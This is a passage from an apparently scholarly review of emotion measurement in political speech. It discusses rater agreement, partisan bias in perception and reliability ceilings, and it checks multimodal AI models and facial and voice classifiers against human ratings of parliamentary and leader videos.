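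Five listeners labelled each clip from an election debate programme, and a clip kept its emotion label only if at least three of them chose the same one. Angry, bored, surprised and interested rarely met this threshold, and the team dropped any emotion with less than 2% of the samples. This left calm, annoyed, worried, enthusiastic and satisfied. Angry fell below the cutoff partly because listeners preferred the milder word "annoyed". Listeners often split three to two between annoyed and worried, or between enthusiastic and satisfied, so the team merged each of these pairs. The final set had 997 clips, or 24% of the usable recordings: 753 calm, 163 annoyed or worried, and 81 enthusiastic or satisfied.

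The best program that deVelasco and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.61 on these three classes. Their headline result of 0.70 comes from a simpler task, deciding whether a clip was neutral or excited. The standard for "excited" was low. Each listener's answer counted as 0 for neutral, 0.5 for slightly excited and 1 for excited, and a clip qualified if the five answers averaged at least 0.25. A clip that three listeners rated slightly excited and two rated neutral therefore counted as excited. A program that called every clip neutral would be right 75% of the time and have an average F1 of about 0.43, so 0.70 is a modest improvement. In predicting the listeners' average scores, the best model explained 30% of the variation in arousal, 11% in valence and 6% in dominance.

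Cauzinille, Evrard and colleagues (2022), in *Annotation of expressive dimensions on a multimodal French corpus of political interviews*, collected 7.5 hours of television interviews from BFM TV and France 2. Two annotators rated arousal from −3 to 3 in one hour of this material, split into 1,699 segments, nearly all under three seconds. Arousal was defined by the energy and vocal effort in the speech, with no reference to feeling. The weighted kappa between the annotators was 0.546, which Cauzinille and colleagues call moderate.

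The annotators hardly used the lower half of the scale. Only 2.1% of segments had an average rating below 0, and none fell below −1. When ratings vary this little, even a poor model can have a small prediction error. The team's better model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.555 points on a seven-point scale, while a program that gave every segment the average score would have an error of about 0.61, the standard deviation of the published ratings.

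Cauzinille and colleagues also tried to rate valence, but found it so difficult in political speech that they left it for later work. This seems to conflict with the Canadian result, where sentiment was the easier scale. Differences in the raters' instructions probably explain this. The Canadian coders judged whether the speaker was being favourable or unfavourable about something, which depends mostly on the words. The French annotators tried to judge valence from vocal expression. A minister who cheerfully attacks an opponent's budget is negative by the Canadian definition but could be positive by the French one. A researcher who compares a program's valence scores with human ratings needs to know which question the raters answered.

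### What a majority vote throws away

Most corpora reduce several raters' opinions to one label. In the Spanish corpus, a clip was labelled "calm" whether all five votes were for calm or three were for calm and two for annoyed. A clip that split two, two and one got no label, so it was left out of the three-class test. As in the Interspeech contest, leaving out the disputed clips made the test easier than one on a complete recording would be.

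The majority vote also doesn't show how much the label depends on who was asked. Suppose 60% of Spanish listeners would call a clip annoyed and the other 40% would call it calm. A random panel of five will have a majority for annoyed only 68% of the time. The other 32% of the time, the label is "calm", and a program that answers "annoyed" is marked wrong even though most listeners would agree with it.

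Averaging scale ratings also loses information about how much coders disagree. An average arousal score of 5 could come from three coders who all chose 5, or from three who chose 2, 5 and 8. In the second case, the disagreement may be what a political scientist wants to know about.

Researchers can instead keep the spread of ratings. deVelasco and colleagues discuss crowd truth, which treats the range of answers as information about the clip, although they went on to use majority labels for their emotion categories. Cauzinille and colleagues raise the related idea of soft labels, which would attach a degree of certainty to each rating. A researcher can train a program to predict the split in ratings for a clip, such as 60% annoyed and 40% calm, and test it against the actual split. The Interspeech contest winners had some success training on all the votes.

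Measuring how much listeners disagree about a clip takes more raters than most projects can afford. If 60% of all listeners would choose a given label, the share observed among five listeners has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 22 percentage points. Five votes are enough to show that listeners disagree, but not to measure by how much.

### Whether raters see their own side differently

Reliability figures do not reveal a bias that all the raters share. If three coders all dislike the governing party and hear its ministers as more hostile than other people would, their scores will still agree. Cochrane and colleagues report the sex of their coders but not their party preferences, and the recordings begin under a Conservative government and end under a Liberal one.

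A direct test would show different viewers the same clip of an unfamiliar politician, change only the party label, and ask which emotion they see. The nearest evidence concerns written statements. *Love is blind* (Haselmayer, Hirsch and Jenny, 2020) asked German voters in February 2017 to rate the tone of invented campaign messages from strongly negative to strongly positive. The experiment randomly varied the party that sent each message, the party it was about and the strength of the wording. Participants also said how likely they were ever to vote for each party. Across 2,937 ratings, people perceived an attack as less negative if it came from, or was aimed at, a party they favoured. Party preference only weakly influenced how they read neutral and positive messages.

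The effect was strongest for the harshest messages and the most committed voters. If the same holds for speech, ratings of heated attacks are most at risk. The effect may not carry over in full, because readers have to imagine the tone of a written message, while listeners can hear that a speaker is shouting.

In *Political Identity and Perceived Threat Predict Negative Perceptions of Outgroup Facial Expressions*, Democrats and Republicans classified happy, angry and surprised faces as positive or negative, after the researchers had assigned each face to the viewer's own political side or the other. The researchers included surprised faces because people can read surprise either way. As the title states, political identity and perceived threat predicted more negative readings of the other side. However, this task is simpler than labelling a speech, and the faces came with a party label, whereas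 coders of real footage would have to recognise the speaker's party themselves.

Viewers also react differently to politicians from different parties. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, a review, describes an experiment that recorded people's facial muscles while they looked at pictures. They tended to copy the expressions of ordinary people, but responded positively to politicians from their own party and negatively to those from the other. *Neural responses to emotional displays by politicians* cites similar work in which people mimicked only happy expressions, and only from politicians on their own side. These experiments measured viewers' reactions and did not ask them to name an emotion, so they show how bias could arise in raters but not whether it does.

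Knowing who is speaking may affect ratings even without party differences. Rosenberg and Hirschberg's listeners recognised about three of the nine candidates on average, and they gave clips from recognised candidates higher charisma ratings (3.28 against 2.99 on a five-point scale). Either familiarity raised the ratings or charismatic candidates were easier to recognise.

The evidence on culture is also indirect. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of American, Palestinian, and Swedish Perception of Charismatic Speech*, Hirschberg, Biadsy and colleagues compared five studies in which American, Palestinian and Swedish listeners rated American political speech, and Americans and Palestinians also rated Palestinian Arabic speech. They concluded that culture influences perceived charisma "to some extent". Charisma is a judgement about a person, not an emotion, but it overlaps with some emotions.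 In the 2005 study, enthusiasm was the statement most closely associated with charisma. Canadian students' ratings may not be the right standard for speeches in Ankara.

An easy precaution is to record each rater's party preference and home country and check whether ratings differ between the groups. A balanced panel would be better still, because opposite biases would partly cancel out in the average.

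### The ceiling that noisy ratings put on accuracy

Even a flawless program could reach a correlation of only about 0.86 on the acted clips mentioned earlier, because the ratings were noisy. The formula behind that figure applies to any set of averaged ratings. Treat the average rating X of a clip as a true value T plus a random error. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. If the error has nothing to do with the program's scores, it adds to the spread of X without changing how X and the program's scores vary together. The correlation therefore shrinks by the ratio of the standard deviation of T to that of X, which is √ρ:

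observed correlation = true correlation × √ρ

For arousal in the Canadian videos, ρ is 0.831, so scores that matched the true value of every clip would correlate with the coders' averages at only √0.831, or 0.91. The table applies the same formula to other ratings. The rows for the French and American studies are approximate because they use the weighted kappa as the reliability of a single rater to estimate the reliability of the average.

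| Ratings | Raters | Reliability of the average | Best possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian transcripts, sentiment | 3 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Canadian videos, arousal | 3 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Canadian transcripts, arousal | 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| French interviews, arousal | 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| US candidates, "angry" | 8 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| US candidates, "desperate" | 8 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The ceiling of 0.91 is slightly too high. The third video coder returned only 519 scores for the 1,020 clips, so at most about half of the clips have ratings from all three viewers. For clips with two ratings, the same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.88.

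Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how well a program would do against noise-free ratings. An observed correlation of 0.50 with the Canadian averages becomes 0.50 / 0.91 = 0.55. The correction is small, so noisy labels explain little of a low score on these clips, where Licht's best multimodal model reached only 0.456. For an emotion like desperation, the ceiling is so low that a test against eight listeners could hardly distinguish a good program from a mediocre one. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 for "desperate" would take about 49 listeners per clip.

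The derivation assumes that errors are random. If the raters and the program make the same mistake, such as labeling every high-pitched voice as agitated, the program's score rises and can even exceed the ceiling. This is especially likely when the same small group of raters labels both the training data and the test data.

The "true value" in the formula is the average rating that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. It measures perceived emotion, not the speaker's inner state, and for arousal the two were unrelated in El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared how people and large language models labelled emotion in written posts, and the models generally agreed with one another more than the people did. Models that have learned from much the same text could well agree for that reason alone, whatever the writer felt.

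## Software scores checked against human raters on political footage

Two studies have checked software emotion scores against human ratings of political footage. Licht tested large multimodal models on speeches in the Canadian parliament, and Major and Tomašević tested a small facial classifier on leaders' YouTube videos.

Automatic coding of political video had already done well on simpler questions than how a politician looks or sounds. *Automated Coding of Political Campaign Advertisement Videos* (Tarr, Hwang and Imai, 2022) compared software with research assistants on 2,468 advertisements from the 2012 and 2014 US elections. The two agreed on 98.4% of decisions about whether an advertisement mentioned each of 83 issues, phrases and names, such as gun control or Barack Obama. Nearly all of these decisions were "no", but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still high at about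 0.77. The software was slightly less accurate at spotting negative advertisements and had more trouble with the mood of the background music, on which human coders also disagreed a good deal.

Rheault and Borwein (2020), in *Modeling Audio Data with Speaker Heterogeneity*, trained neural networks on annotated political videos to measure sentiment, activation and anxiety. They named two obstacles, differences between speakers and disagreement among coders, which also limit the newer studies.

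### Multimodal models on actors and in parliament

Licht used two sets of clips. In the easier set, RAVDESS, 24 actors say "Dogs are sitting by the door" or "Kids are talking by the door", either neutrally or with a named emotion at normal or strong intensity. Ten people rated the intensity of each clip from 1 to 5. The harder set is Cochrane and colleagues' clips from Question Period, in which the speaker often stands among other members. Three doctoral students rated these clips for arousal. Licht managed to download 595 of the 635 English clips and rescaled their ratings to run from 1 to 9.

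Eight multimodal models, all released in 2025, then rated 624 of the actors' clips and 314 of the parliamentary ones. Licht tested each model with zero, three and five example clips, each paired with its human rating and taken from a speaker who did not appear in the test. Licht also ran the models that can write out reasoning before answering both with reasoning and with little or none, which made 32 set-ups for each kind of footage.

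For each model, the table shows the set-up that correlated most strongly with the average human ratings, and its typical error (root mean square). Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.125 is one point on the nine-point scale used for parliament.

| Model | Actors: correlation | Actors: error | Parliament: correlation | Parliament: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.671 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.135 |
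| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.690 | 0.196 | 0.432 | 0.216 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.704 | 0.167 | 0.412 | 0.183 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.715 | 0.134 | 0.410 | 0.148 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 0.644 | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 3B | 0.525 | 0.158 | 0.326 | 0.142 |
| TowerVideo 9B | 0.484 | 0.260 | 0.258 | 0.174 |
| TowerVideo 2B | 0.329 | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Always guessing the average | none | 0.145 | none | 0.123 |

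Every model did much worse on the parliamentary footage than on the actors' clips. The best correlation with human ratings of arousal fell from 0.715 to 0.456, or from 0.83 to 0.50 after correction for noise in the ratings. The average human ratings vary almost as much in the parliamentary footage as in the actors' clips, so a narrower range of arousal explains little of the fall.

The reliability figures can also be used to estimate how many human raters a model matches. Ten raters of the actors' studio clips have a joint reliability of 0.74, which implies that a single rater would correlate with the true value at only about 0.47. The best model's correlation was 0.83, which is what a panel of about eight raters would reach. The Canadian students who rated the parliamentary clips were much more consistent. One of them alone would correlate with the true value at between 0.7 and 0.8, well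 above the 0.50 reached by the best model of the same kind.

If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.456 means that the model and the average human rating will agree about 65% of the time on which speaker is more worked up in two randomly chosen clips. Chance agreement would be 50%, and the best model on the actors' clips would agree about 75% of the time.

The 0.456 is the best of 32 results, which biases it slightly upward, and its standard error is about 0.05. The top few models on the parliamentary footage are therefore too close to rank, but the difference between the results for actors and for parliament is much too large to be chance.

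### Models that did worse than guessing the average

Giving every parliamentary clip the average rating would produce a typical error of 0.123, about one point on the nine-point scale. Only one of the 32 set-ups, TowerVideo 2B with three examples, had a lower error (0.122), and its scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings. On the actors' clips, two set-ups had a lower error than guessing the average.

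Scores that track which clips are more aroused can still have a large error, because they may be too high, too low or too spread out. A researcher can correct this by rating some clips by hand and rescaling the model's scores to match. With the best possible rescaling, the error of the best parliamentary set-up would be 0.123 × √(1 − 0.456²), or 0.109. That is only 11% lower than the error from guessing the average, compared with 30% lower for the actors' clips after the same correction. Scores like these could be somewhat useful for comparing large groups of speeches, but a single speech's score, such as an arousal of 6.4, would be worth little.

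Worked examples mainly taught the models how to use the scale. With three examples, Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B's error on recordings of actors fell from 0.495 to 0.173, but its correlation also fell, from 0.644 to 0.609. Reasoning did not help consistently either. On parliamentary footage, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's correlation from 0.362 to 0.456 with five examples, but lowered Qwen 3 Omni Thinking's from 0.387 to 0.337 with no examples. After reasoning, a model puts nearly all its probability on a single number, so the probability-weighted average loses the fine gradations it was meant to provide.

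The scores were at least repeatable. In February 2026 Licht reran three of the open models on new hardware with updated software, and the new scores had correlations of 0.96 to 0.996 with the old ones. Gemini's scores for the same clip typically varied by less than 0.2 points on a 9-point scale.

### Removing noise and background

Heckling and people moving in the background are plausible causes of the poor results. To test this, Licht took 150 of the parliamentary clips, used a filter to suppress background noise, and turned every pixel outside the speaker's body white. Four models then rated both the original and the cleaned clips, in nine set-ups.

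After cleaning, the correlation with human ratings rose in four set-ups and fell in five. The largest rise was from 0.355 to 0.402 and the largest fall from 0.325 to 0.256. With 150 clips the standard errors are around 0.08, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but if the cleaning worked, it rules out noise and background as the main explanation. Masking the background does not correct for a face turned away from the camera, and Licht names head and body posture as something to test next.

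### Sentiment from words and from video

The models agreed with human raters more closely on sentiment than on arousal, and most closely when they scored sentiment from transcripts instead of video. Given no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced sentiment scores for the transcripts that correlated at 0.869 with the ratings of people who had read them, and scores for the videos that correlated at 0.599 with the ratings of people who had watched them. For Qwen 3 Omni Instruct, the correlations were 0.868 and 0.581.

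Correcting for noise in the ratings, which was greater among viewers, raises Gemini's figures to about 0.90 for text and 0.66 for video, but most of the gap remains. The videos have sound, so the models had the words in both cases, but they used them less well when the words came with a voice, a face and a noisy chamber.

A researcher who wants to know how positive a speech seemed to viewers might therefore do as well with a transcript as with video. Readers' and viewers' average ratings correlated at 0.711. If Gemini's text scores are related to viewers' ratings only through readers' ratings, they should correlate with viewers' ratings at roughly 0.869 × 0.711 = 0.62, about the same as its video scores do. This is a rough estimate that nobody seems to have tested directly, and it cannot be extended to arousal, because readers and viewers mean different things by that term.

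### Errors that differ between women and men

A model distorts comparisons between men and women if it underestimates one group more than the other. Licht measured this by subtracting the human average from the model's score for each clip and averaging the differences separately for men and women. In parliament, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored men's arousal 0.061 too low and women's 0.030 too low. This raised women's scores relative to men's by 0.031, or a quarter of a point on the nine-point scale. The calculation leaves out random error, which averages to about zero in both groups.

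The table gives this gap for the five models that Licht examined, each with three worked examples. A positive gap means the model made women look more aroused. The figure in brackets is the size of the gap in standard errors, and about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Model | Gap on actors | Gap in parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.010 (0.3) | 0.034 (1.7) |
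| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.065 (2.2) | 0.031 (1.8) |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.002 (0.1) | 0.028 (1.7) |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.080 (2.4) | 0.024 (1.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 0.048 (1.3) | −0.039 (2.3) |

Licht's main text presents stronger evidence than this, reporting significant gaps between men and women for four of the five models on actors and for all five in parliament. But its test exaggerates the certainty of those results. It draws 120 random resamples of the clips, calculates the average errors for men and for women in each, and then runs a t-test as if each resample were new footage. With 12,000 resamples, the t-values would be ten times as large without any new ratings. The spread of the resampled results is itself the standard error, and the parliamentary figures in brackets use it, calculated from the published effect sizes. The figures for actors come from a regression in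 Licht's supplement that accounts for each actor appearing in many clips. The test set appears to contain only 12 actors, so a couple of unusually expressive people could produce a gap.

The bias is reasonably well established for two models when they rate actors. In parliament, four of the five gaps are in the same direction, but each is small enough to be due to chance, and the gaps are not independent evidence because the models all rated the same clips. The standard errors for parliament would probably be larger if they accounted for members who appear more than once.

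The human ratings may be biased too. With the emotion, intensity and sentence held constant, people rated women actors about 0.055 higher than men. The women may have performed more intensely, or the raters may have perceived the same intensity as stronger in women. If the raters were biased in this way, a model with a positive gap would add its own bias to theirs.

### The finding about opposition speakers

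Researchers usually want to compare groups of speeches rather than score single clips, so Licht tested a typical comparison. He used a regression to estimate whether opposition members are more aroused than government members, controlling for party, gender and age. The table gives the estimated difference in points on the nine-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Source of the arousal ratings | Opposition minus government | After correction with 75 human ratings |
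|---|---|---|
| Human average | 1.05 (0.28) | |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.05 (0.42) | 1.23 (0.42) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 (0.37) | 1.12 (0.35) |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.70 (0.30) | 1.01 (0.36) |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.65 (0.31) | 0.90 (0.32) |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 0.23 (0.27) | 0.65 (0.30) |

Four of the five models led to the same conclusion as the human ratings, although none correlated with those ratings above about 0.43 in this set-up. The conclusions can agree because random errors in the scores are equally common among opposition and government speakers and cancel out when each group is averaged. The errors still make the estimate less precise. Gemini 3 Flash's standard error is 50% larger than that of the human ratings, so a study that relied on it would need more than twice as many clips for the same precision.

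The estimates in the last column come from design-based supervised learning. Researchers draw a random sample of clips, here 75, and have people rate them. The differences between the human and model ratings show how the model's errors vary with the things being compared, and the method uses this to correct the estimate for all the clips. With this correction, even the ratings from Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B led to the right conclusion.

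In the same regressions, human ratings showed no clear difference between men and women (men were 0.07 points higher, with a standard error of 0.11). Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B's scores put men 0.37 points higher, more than three standard errors from zero, so a researcher with only those scores would have reported a gender difference that viewers did not see. All five models also exaggerated the effect of age. Viewers rated members aged 45 to 54 about 0.3 points lower than younger ones, while the models rated them 0.6 to 0.8 points lower. Model scores can distort a comparison when their errors are correlated with the characteristic being compared, and Licht presents the opposition result as a single example that may not generalise.

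### A facial classifier on leaders from 15 countries

Major and Tomašević used a much smaller tool, a free facial classifier that researchers can run without a large budget. Its developers trained it on FER2013, a set of about 30,000 photographs, each 48 pixels square, collected by searching Google Images for words such as "blissful" and "enraged". The classifier labels 66% of that set correctly, about the same as people do. Nobody has published how many people labelled the photographs or how well they agreed.

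The study covers 44 leaders, with five videos each from official channels. It classified their parties as populist or pluralist using a 2019 expert survey. Each frame's negative score was the sum of its scores for anger, disgust, fear and sadness. In the 203 videos that the software could process, the average negative score was 0.616 for populist leaders and 0.500 for pluralists.

To check the classifier, five coders with basic training labelled 514 randomly chosen frames. They recorded whether they could clearly see the politician's face and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between pairs of coders ranged from 30% to 70%, and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.231. Three or more coders agreed on 458 of the frames, and on these the classifier matched the majority label 55.2% of the time (kappa 0.311). Limiting the comparison to frames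 with a clearly visible face raised agreement to 59.8%, but kappa rose only to 0.320.

These coders set a low standard. If kappa is treated as a rough stand-in for correlation, a sixth coder would agree with the majority of the other five at about 0.37, so the classifier did nearly as well as another person might have. The comparison slightly favors the classifier because it leaves out the 56 frames on which the coders had no majority, which were probably the most ambiguous. Single frames are also hard to judge because they often catch a speaker in the middle of a word. People watching the video would have more information, and might agree more with one another and less with the classifier.

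### What averaging 300 frames can repair

Major and Tomašević acknowledge the modest agreement, but argue that averaging over 300 frames per video makes their results robust to mistakes on "a smaller number of individual frames". However, the software made mistakes on 40% to 45% of the frames checked. Their argument could still hold if the mistakes were random, because an average can be accurate even when most individual scores are not.

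A frame's score can be modelled as t + b + e, where t is the score viewers would give, b is an error that stays the same throughout the video, and e is an error that varies at random from frame to frame. Averaging over n frames divides the standard deviation of the random error by √n. If e has a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging over 300 frames reduces it to 0.3 / √300 = 0.017, which is negligible. Averaging does not reduce b, which could arise, for example, if the classifier scored a leader's heavy brow as anger in every frame.

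In practice errors fall between these extremes, because neighbouring frames show the same face in the same light. If the errors on any two frames have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average of n frames is 0.3 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.1 and n = 300 this is 0.096, the same as for about ten independent frames. Using thousands of frames would only lower it to 0.095, compared with a difference of 0.116 between populists and pluralists.

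The coders' check provides some evidence about which kind of error the classifier makes. From its published hit rates and precision, it is possible to work out how often each label occurred in the frames with a clearly visible face:

| Label | Majority of coders | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | about 11% | about 20% |
| Neutral | about 27% | about 31% |
| Negative | about 62% | about 48% |

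The classifier reported nearly twice as many positive faces as the coders did. The coders' majority judgment matched only 27% of its positive labels, compared with 80% of its negative labels. Random mistakes spread equally in all directions would also inflate the rarest label, but even an average over a million such frames would still contain too many positive faces. The size of the error in the whole set of videos is less certain, because happiness or surprise had the highest score in fewer than 10% of those frames.

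If the error rates were the same for every leader, they would shrink the difference between populists and pluralists, not create it. In the checked frames, the classifier labeled 62% of negative faces as negative, and about 26% of the other faces. A leader who looked negative 80% of the time would therefore score 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 26% ≈ 55%, and one who looked negative half the time would score 44%, so a real difference of 30 points would appear as 11.

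The error rates cannot be the same for every leader. At these rates, even someone who looked negative in every frame would get that label only about 62% of the time. Yet in "Special Message from President Trump", a video from December 2020, the software scored a negative emotion as dominant in almost every frame. The classifier's mistakes therefore cluster by video, so 300 frames provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent frames.

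Errors specific to individual leaders can still cancel out across a group if they are unrelated to populism. The relevant sample size is then the 44 leaders, not the 60,900 frames. Major and Tomašević treated the 203 videos as independent when testing the difference and obtained a t-value of 4.69. In the worst case, where all of a leader's videos have the same score, the t-value would drop to about 2.2, which is just significant. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance in which leaders were sampled.

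The difference between populists' and pluralists' scores could still come from something other than emotion. The sample mixes speeches, press conferences and advertisements. If populists' popular videos contain more shouting at rallies, and the classifier labels an open, shouting mouth as fear or sadness, populists will score as more negative even if viewers see only enthusiasm. The size of the difference also depends on how frames are sampled. When Major and Tomašević took every 50th frame instead of 300 evenly spaced ones, it fell from 0.116 to 0.091, and in Serbia, Croatia and South Africa the pluralists scored as more negative.

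Major and Tomašević published their coders' labels, so anyone can compare the classifier's mistakes on populists and pluralists. With roughly 200 labelled frames in each group, a large difference in error rates would show up. If the classifier mislabels neutral faces as negative equally often in both groups, the main finding gains a good deal of support.

### Newer models and errors that do not cancel

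Licht tested models from 2025, and the facial classifier's design dates from 2017, so neither study shows what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The closest newer evidence is in *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026), which tested six models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and two of the Qwen models from Licht's study. The videos were 603 German-language news clips from TikTok, 400 clips from a hate-speech collection and 650 sitcom clips that people had labelled for sarcasm. None of the tasks was to rate a politician's emotion, but sarcasm and hostility are close to what researchers look for in debates.

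Pipal and colleagues gave the same models the same clips in different forms, such as a transcript, still frames with sound, or the full video. On seven questions about the news clips, such as whether the story was negative or concerned a conflict, the models' average macro-F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 with video and from 0.52 to 0.80 with text taken from the speech and the screen. Three models did better with text and three with video. The models made different mistakes with text than with video, but giving them both rarely worked much better than giving them the better one alone. This fits Licht's finding that models use words less well when the words come with pictures and sound.

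They also removed the sound from some clips to test whether the models used it. Performance could drop substantially for hate speech and sarcasm, but it hardly changed on another task. The same check would be valuable for arousal scores for parliamentary speeches, because scores that stayed the same without the voice would clearly not be measuring delivery.

The results on averages matter most for political research. For each model and question, Pipal and colleagues chose the most accurate form of input that a researcher could use in practice. They then compared the share of clips that the model and the human coders put in a category. The two shares differed by more than ten percentage points in 45% of cases. Each share is an average over 400 to 650 clips, so random mistakes that were equally likely in both directions would have largely cancelled out, but the models' mistakes leaned in one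 direction.

Higher accuracy on single clips did not reliably bring results closer to those from human codes. When Pipal and colleagues used the labels to study which news videos attract more engagement, the most accurate form of input came closest to the human-coded results in only 17 of 42 comparisons. A researcher who picks the tool with the best score on single clips may therefore pick the wrong one for estimating how often leaders look angry, or whether anger is associated with votes.

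## Different tools run on the same politicians

Two programs that measure the same emotion should give scores that rise and fall together on the same footage. Checking this takes no human raters, so a researcher can do it on many hours of speeches. Much of the work on politicians comes from Khurshid Ahmad's group at Trinity College Dublin, which has produced a conference paper and four master's theses. The theses share a supervisor and some of their videos, so they aren't four independent results.

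In the conference paper *Comparing the Performance of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems on Real-Life Videos*, Ahmad, Wang, Vogel and colleagues (2021) ran three face programs on 45 videos of politicians aged 40 to 78. The programs were Microsoft's Azure Face API, Affectiva's AFFDEX and Emotient's Facet. Facet was the most accurate of the eight commercial products in the benchmark comparison described earlier. The three programs gave similar scores for some emotions, especially joy, and different scores for others, such as anger.

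The fullest comparison is a master's thesis by Jiang (2022), *Performance Comparison of Emotion Recognition Systems*. It uses 45 speeches by 15 Chinese politicians, all in Chinese, and 212 speeches by 56 politicians from ten other countries, mostly in English. Jiang ran AFFDEX and Facet on the faces and two free programs, openSMILE and openVokaturi, on the voices. The face programs scored each frame, and the voice programs scored two-second segments of audio. The thesis covers only joy and anger.

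The table shows the rank correlation between the two programs of each kind. The correlation is 1 if both put the frames or clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Programs compared | Emotion | Actors | Politicians, other countries | Politicians, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFDEX and Facet (face) | Joy | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| AFFDEX and Facet (face) | Anger | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
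| openSMILE and openVokaturi (voice) | Joy | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| openSMILE and openVokaturi (voice) | Anger | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The figures for the actors overstate how well the voice programs perform, because the recordings come from EMO-DB, which the developers of both programs had used for training. Datta's *Ethnicity, Gender, and Language*, another of the master's theses, also found that agreement between these two programs fell quickly on databases they had not been trained on. For faces, part of the drop occurs because Jiang compared one score per clip for the actors but one per frame for the politicians, and single frames are noisier.

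Nearly all of these correlations are statistically significant, but that means little with 340,124 frames from only 15 Chinese politicians. Even the correlation of 0.01 between the two face programs' joy scores for the Chinese men was significant.

The tools can disagree widely on a single recording. In one speech, AFFDEX's anger score peaked at 181.5 seconds and Facet's at 222.2 seconds. In another example, openVokaturi gave a two-second segment a 99.99% probability of anger, while openSMILE's probability of anger never rose above 2.6% anywhere in the recording.

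Agreement was lower for the Chinese politicians in every row. Jiang suggests that the programs' training data contained few Asian faces and no Mandarin. The Chinese speeches may also have varied less in emotion. Their most frequent words include "work", "epidemic" and "prevent", so many of them were probably official briefings. If speakers hardly ever look joyful, joy scores will be mostly noise, and the scores from two programs won't correlate. The data in the thesis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

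### Same frames, different emotions

A third master's thesis, *Investigating the significance of head orientation in Automatic Emotion Recognition Systems* (Kidambi Murali, 2022), ran AFFDEX and Facet on 221 videos of politicians, chief executives and their spokespeople, and the tools differed on joy and anger. Facet rated joy the strongest emotion in 36% of frames, and AFFDEX did so in 13.7%. In one politician's coronavirus briefing, Facet labelled 30% of frames as angry and AFFDEX 50%.

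The two programs agreed much better on which way the head was facing, with correlations of 0.88 for turning left or right, 0.83 for tilting sideways and 0.70 for nodding up or down. They had evidently found the same faces in the same frames, so most of the disagreement must arise later, when the software assigns an emotion to a face.

The tools also seem to rely on different facial movements. In Jiang's data, Facet's joy score correlated strongly with the pulled-up lip corner of a smile (action unit 12), at 0.86 for Chinese politicians and 0.88 for the others. AFFDEX's joy score correlated less strongly with that movement for the others (0.47), and for Chinese politicians it correlated most strongly with parted lips (action unit 25), at 0.35. Among the Chinese women, parted lips correlated with AFFDEX's joy score at 0.64 and with its anger score at 0.53. People part their lips whenever they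 talk, so some of these scores may reflect speech.

Tools can also differ in which frames they fail to process. Datta describes a video in which AFFDEX processed 5,283 frames and Facet only 19. Zooming in on the face raised Facet's count to 4,739. A study that averaged Facet's scores without checking the frame count would have based its results for that speech on 19 frames.

### Face against voice against words

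Jiang also compared the face programs with the voice programs. Each program labelled every two-second piece with its most probable emotion, and kappa measured how often two programs agreed, beyond chance, that a piece was joyful, or that it was angry. For the Chinese speeches, Jiang also scored the text by counting positive and negative words using two Chinese sentiment dictionaries. The table gives the lowest and highest kappa among the four pairs of programs in each comparison.

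| Comparison | Joy (or positive words) | Anger (or negative words) |
|---|---|---|
| Face and voice, other countries | 0.007 to 0.036 | −0.018 to 0.033 |
| Face and voice, China | −0.053 to 0.012 | −0.002 to 0.016 |
| Words and face or voice, China | 0.000 to 0.065 | −0.027 to −0.002 |

Agreement was close to chance throughout, partly because of the study's design. For Chinese men, kappa between openSMILE and both face programs was exactly 0 for joy and for anger. Kappa is 0 when one program never gives the label, so openSMILE probably labelled none of these men's speech as joyful or angry. The text was scored in two-second pieces of about four words each, and only one word in eight was listed as positive or negative in either dictionary. Most pieces therefore had few or no emotional words to compare with the face and voice labels.

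Text scores also depend on the transcript. In Jiang's automatic transcripts, 5.3% of characters were wrong. Datta tested transcription services on politicians' speeches from 11 countries and measured word error rates of about 80% with Google's service and 28% with Descript.

One of Jiang's explanations for the low agreement is "emotional leakage", the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's idea that a feeling someone tries to hide may still show in the face. A politician might control the voice better than the face, so that the two really do differ. But programs that read the same face already disagree, which limits how well any face score can match a voice score. Even if face and voice always expressed the same joy, a face program and a voice program would correlate at only about √(0.12 × 0.18) = 0.15 for the Chinese speeches and √(0.35 × 0.30) = 0.32 for the others. The kappas for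 the other countries are well below 0.32, so noise may not be the whole explanation. This comparison is rough, because kappa for a rare label usually comes out lower than a correlation between scores.

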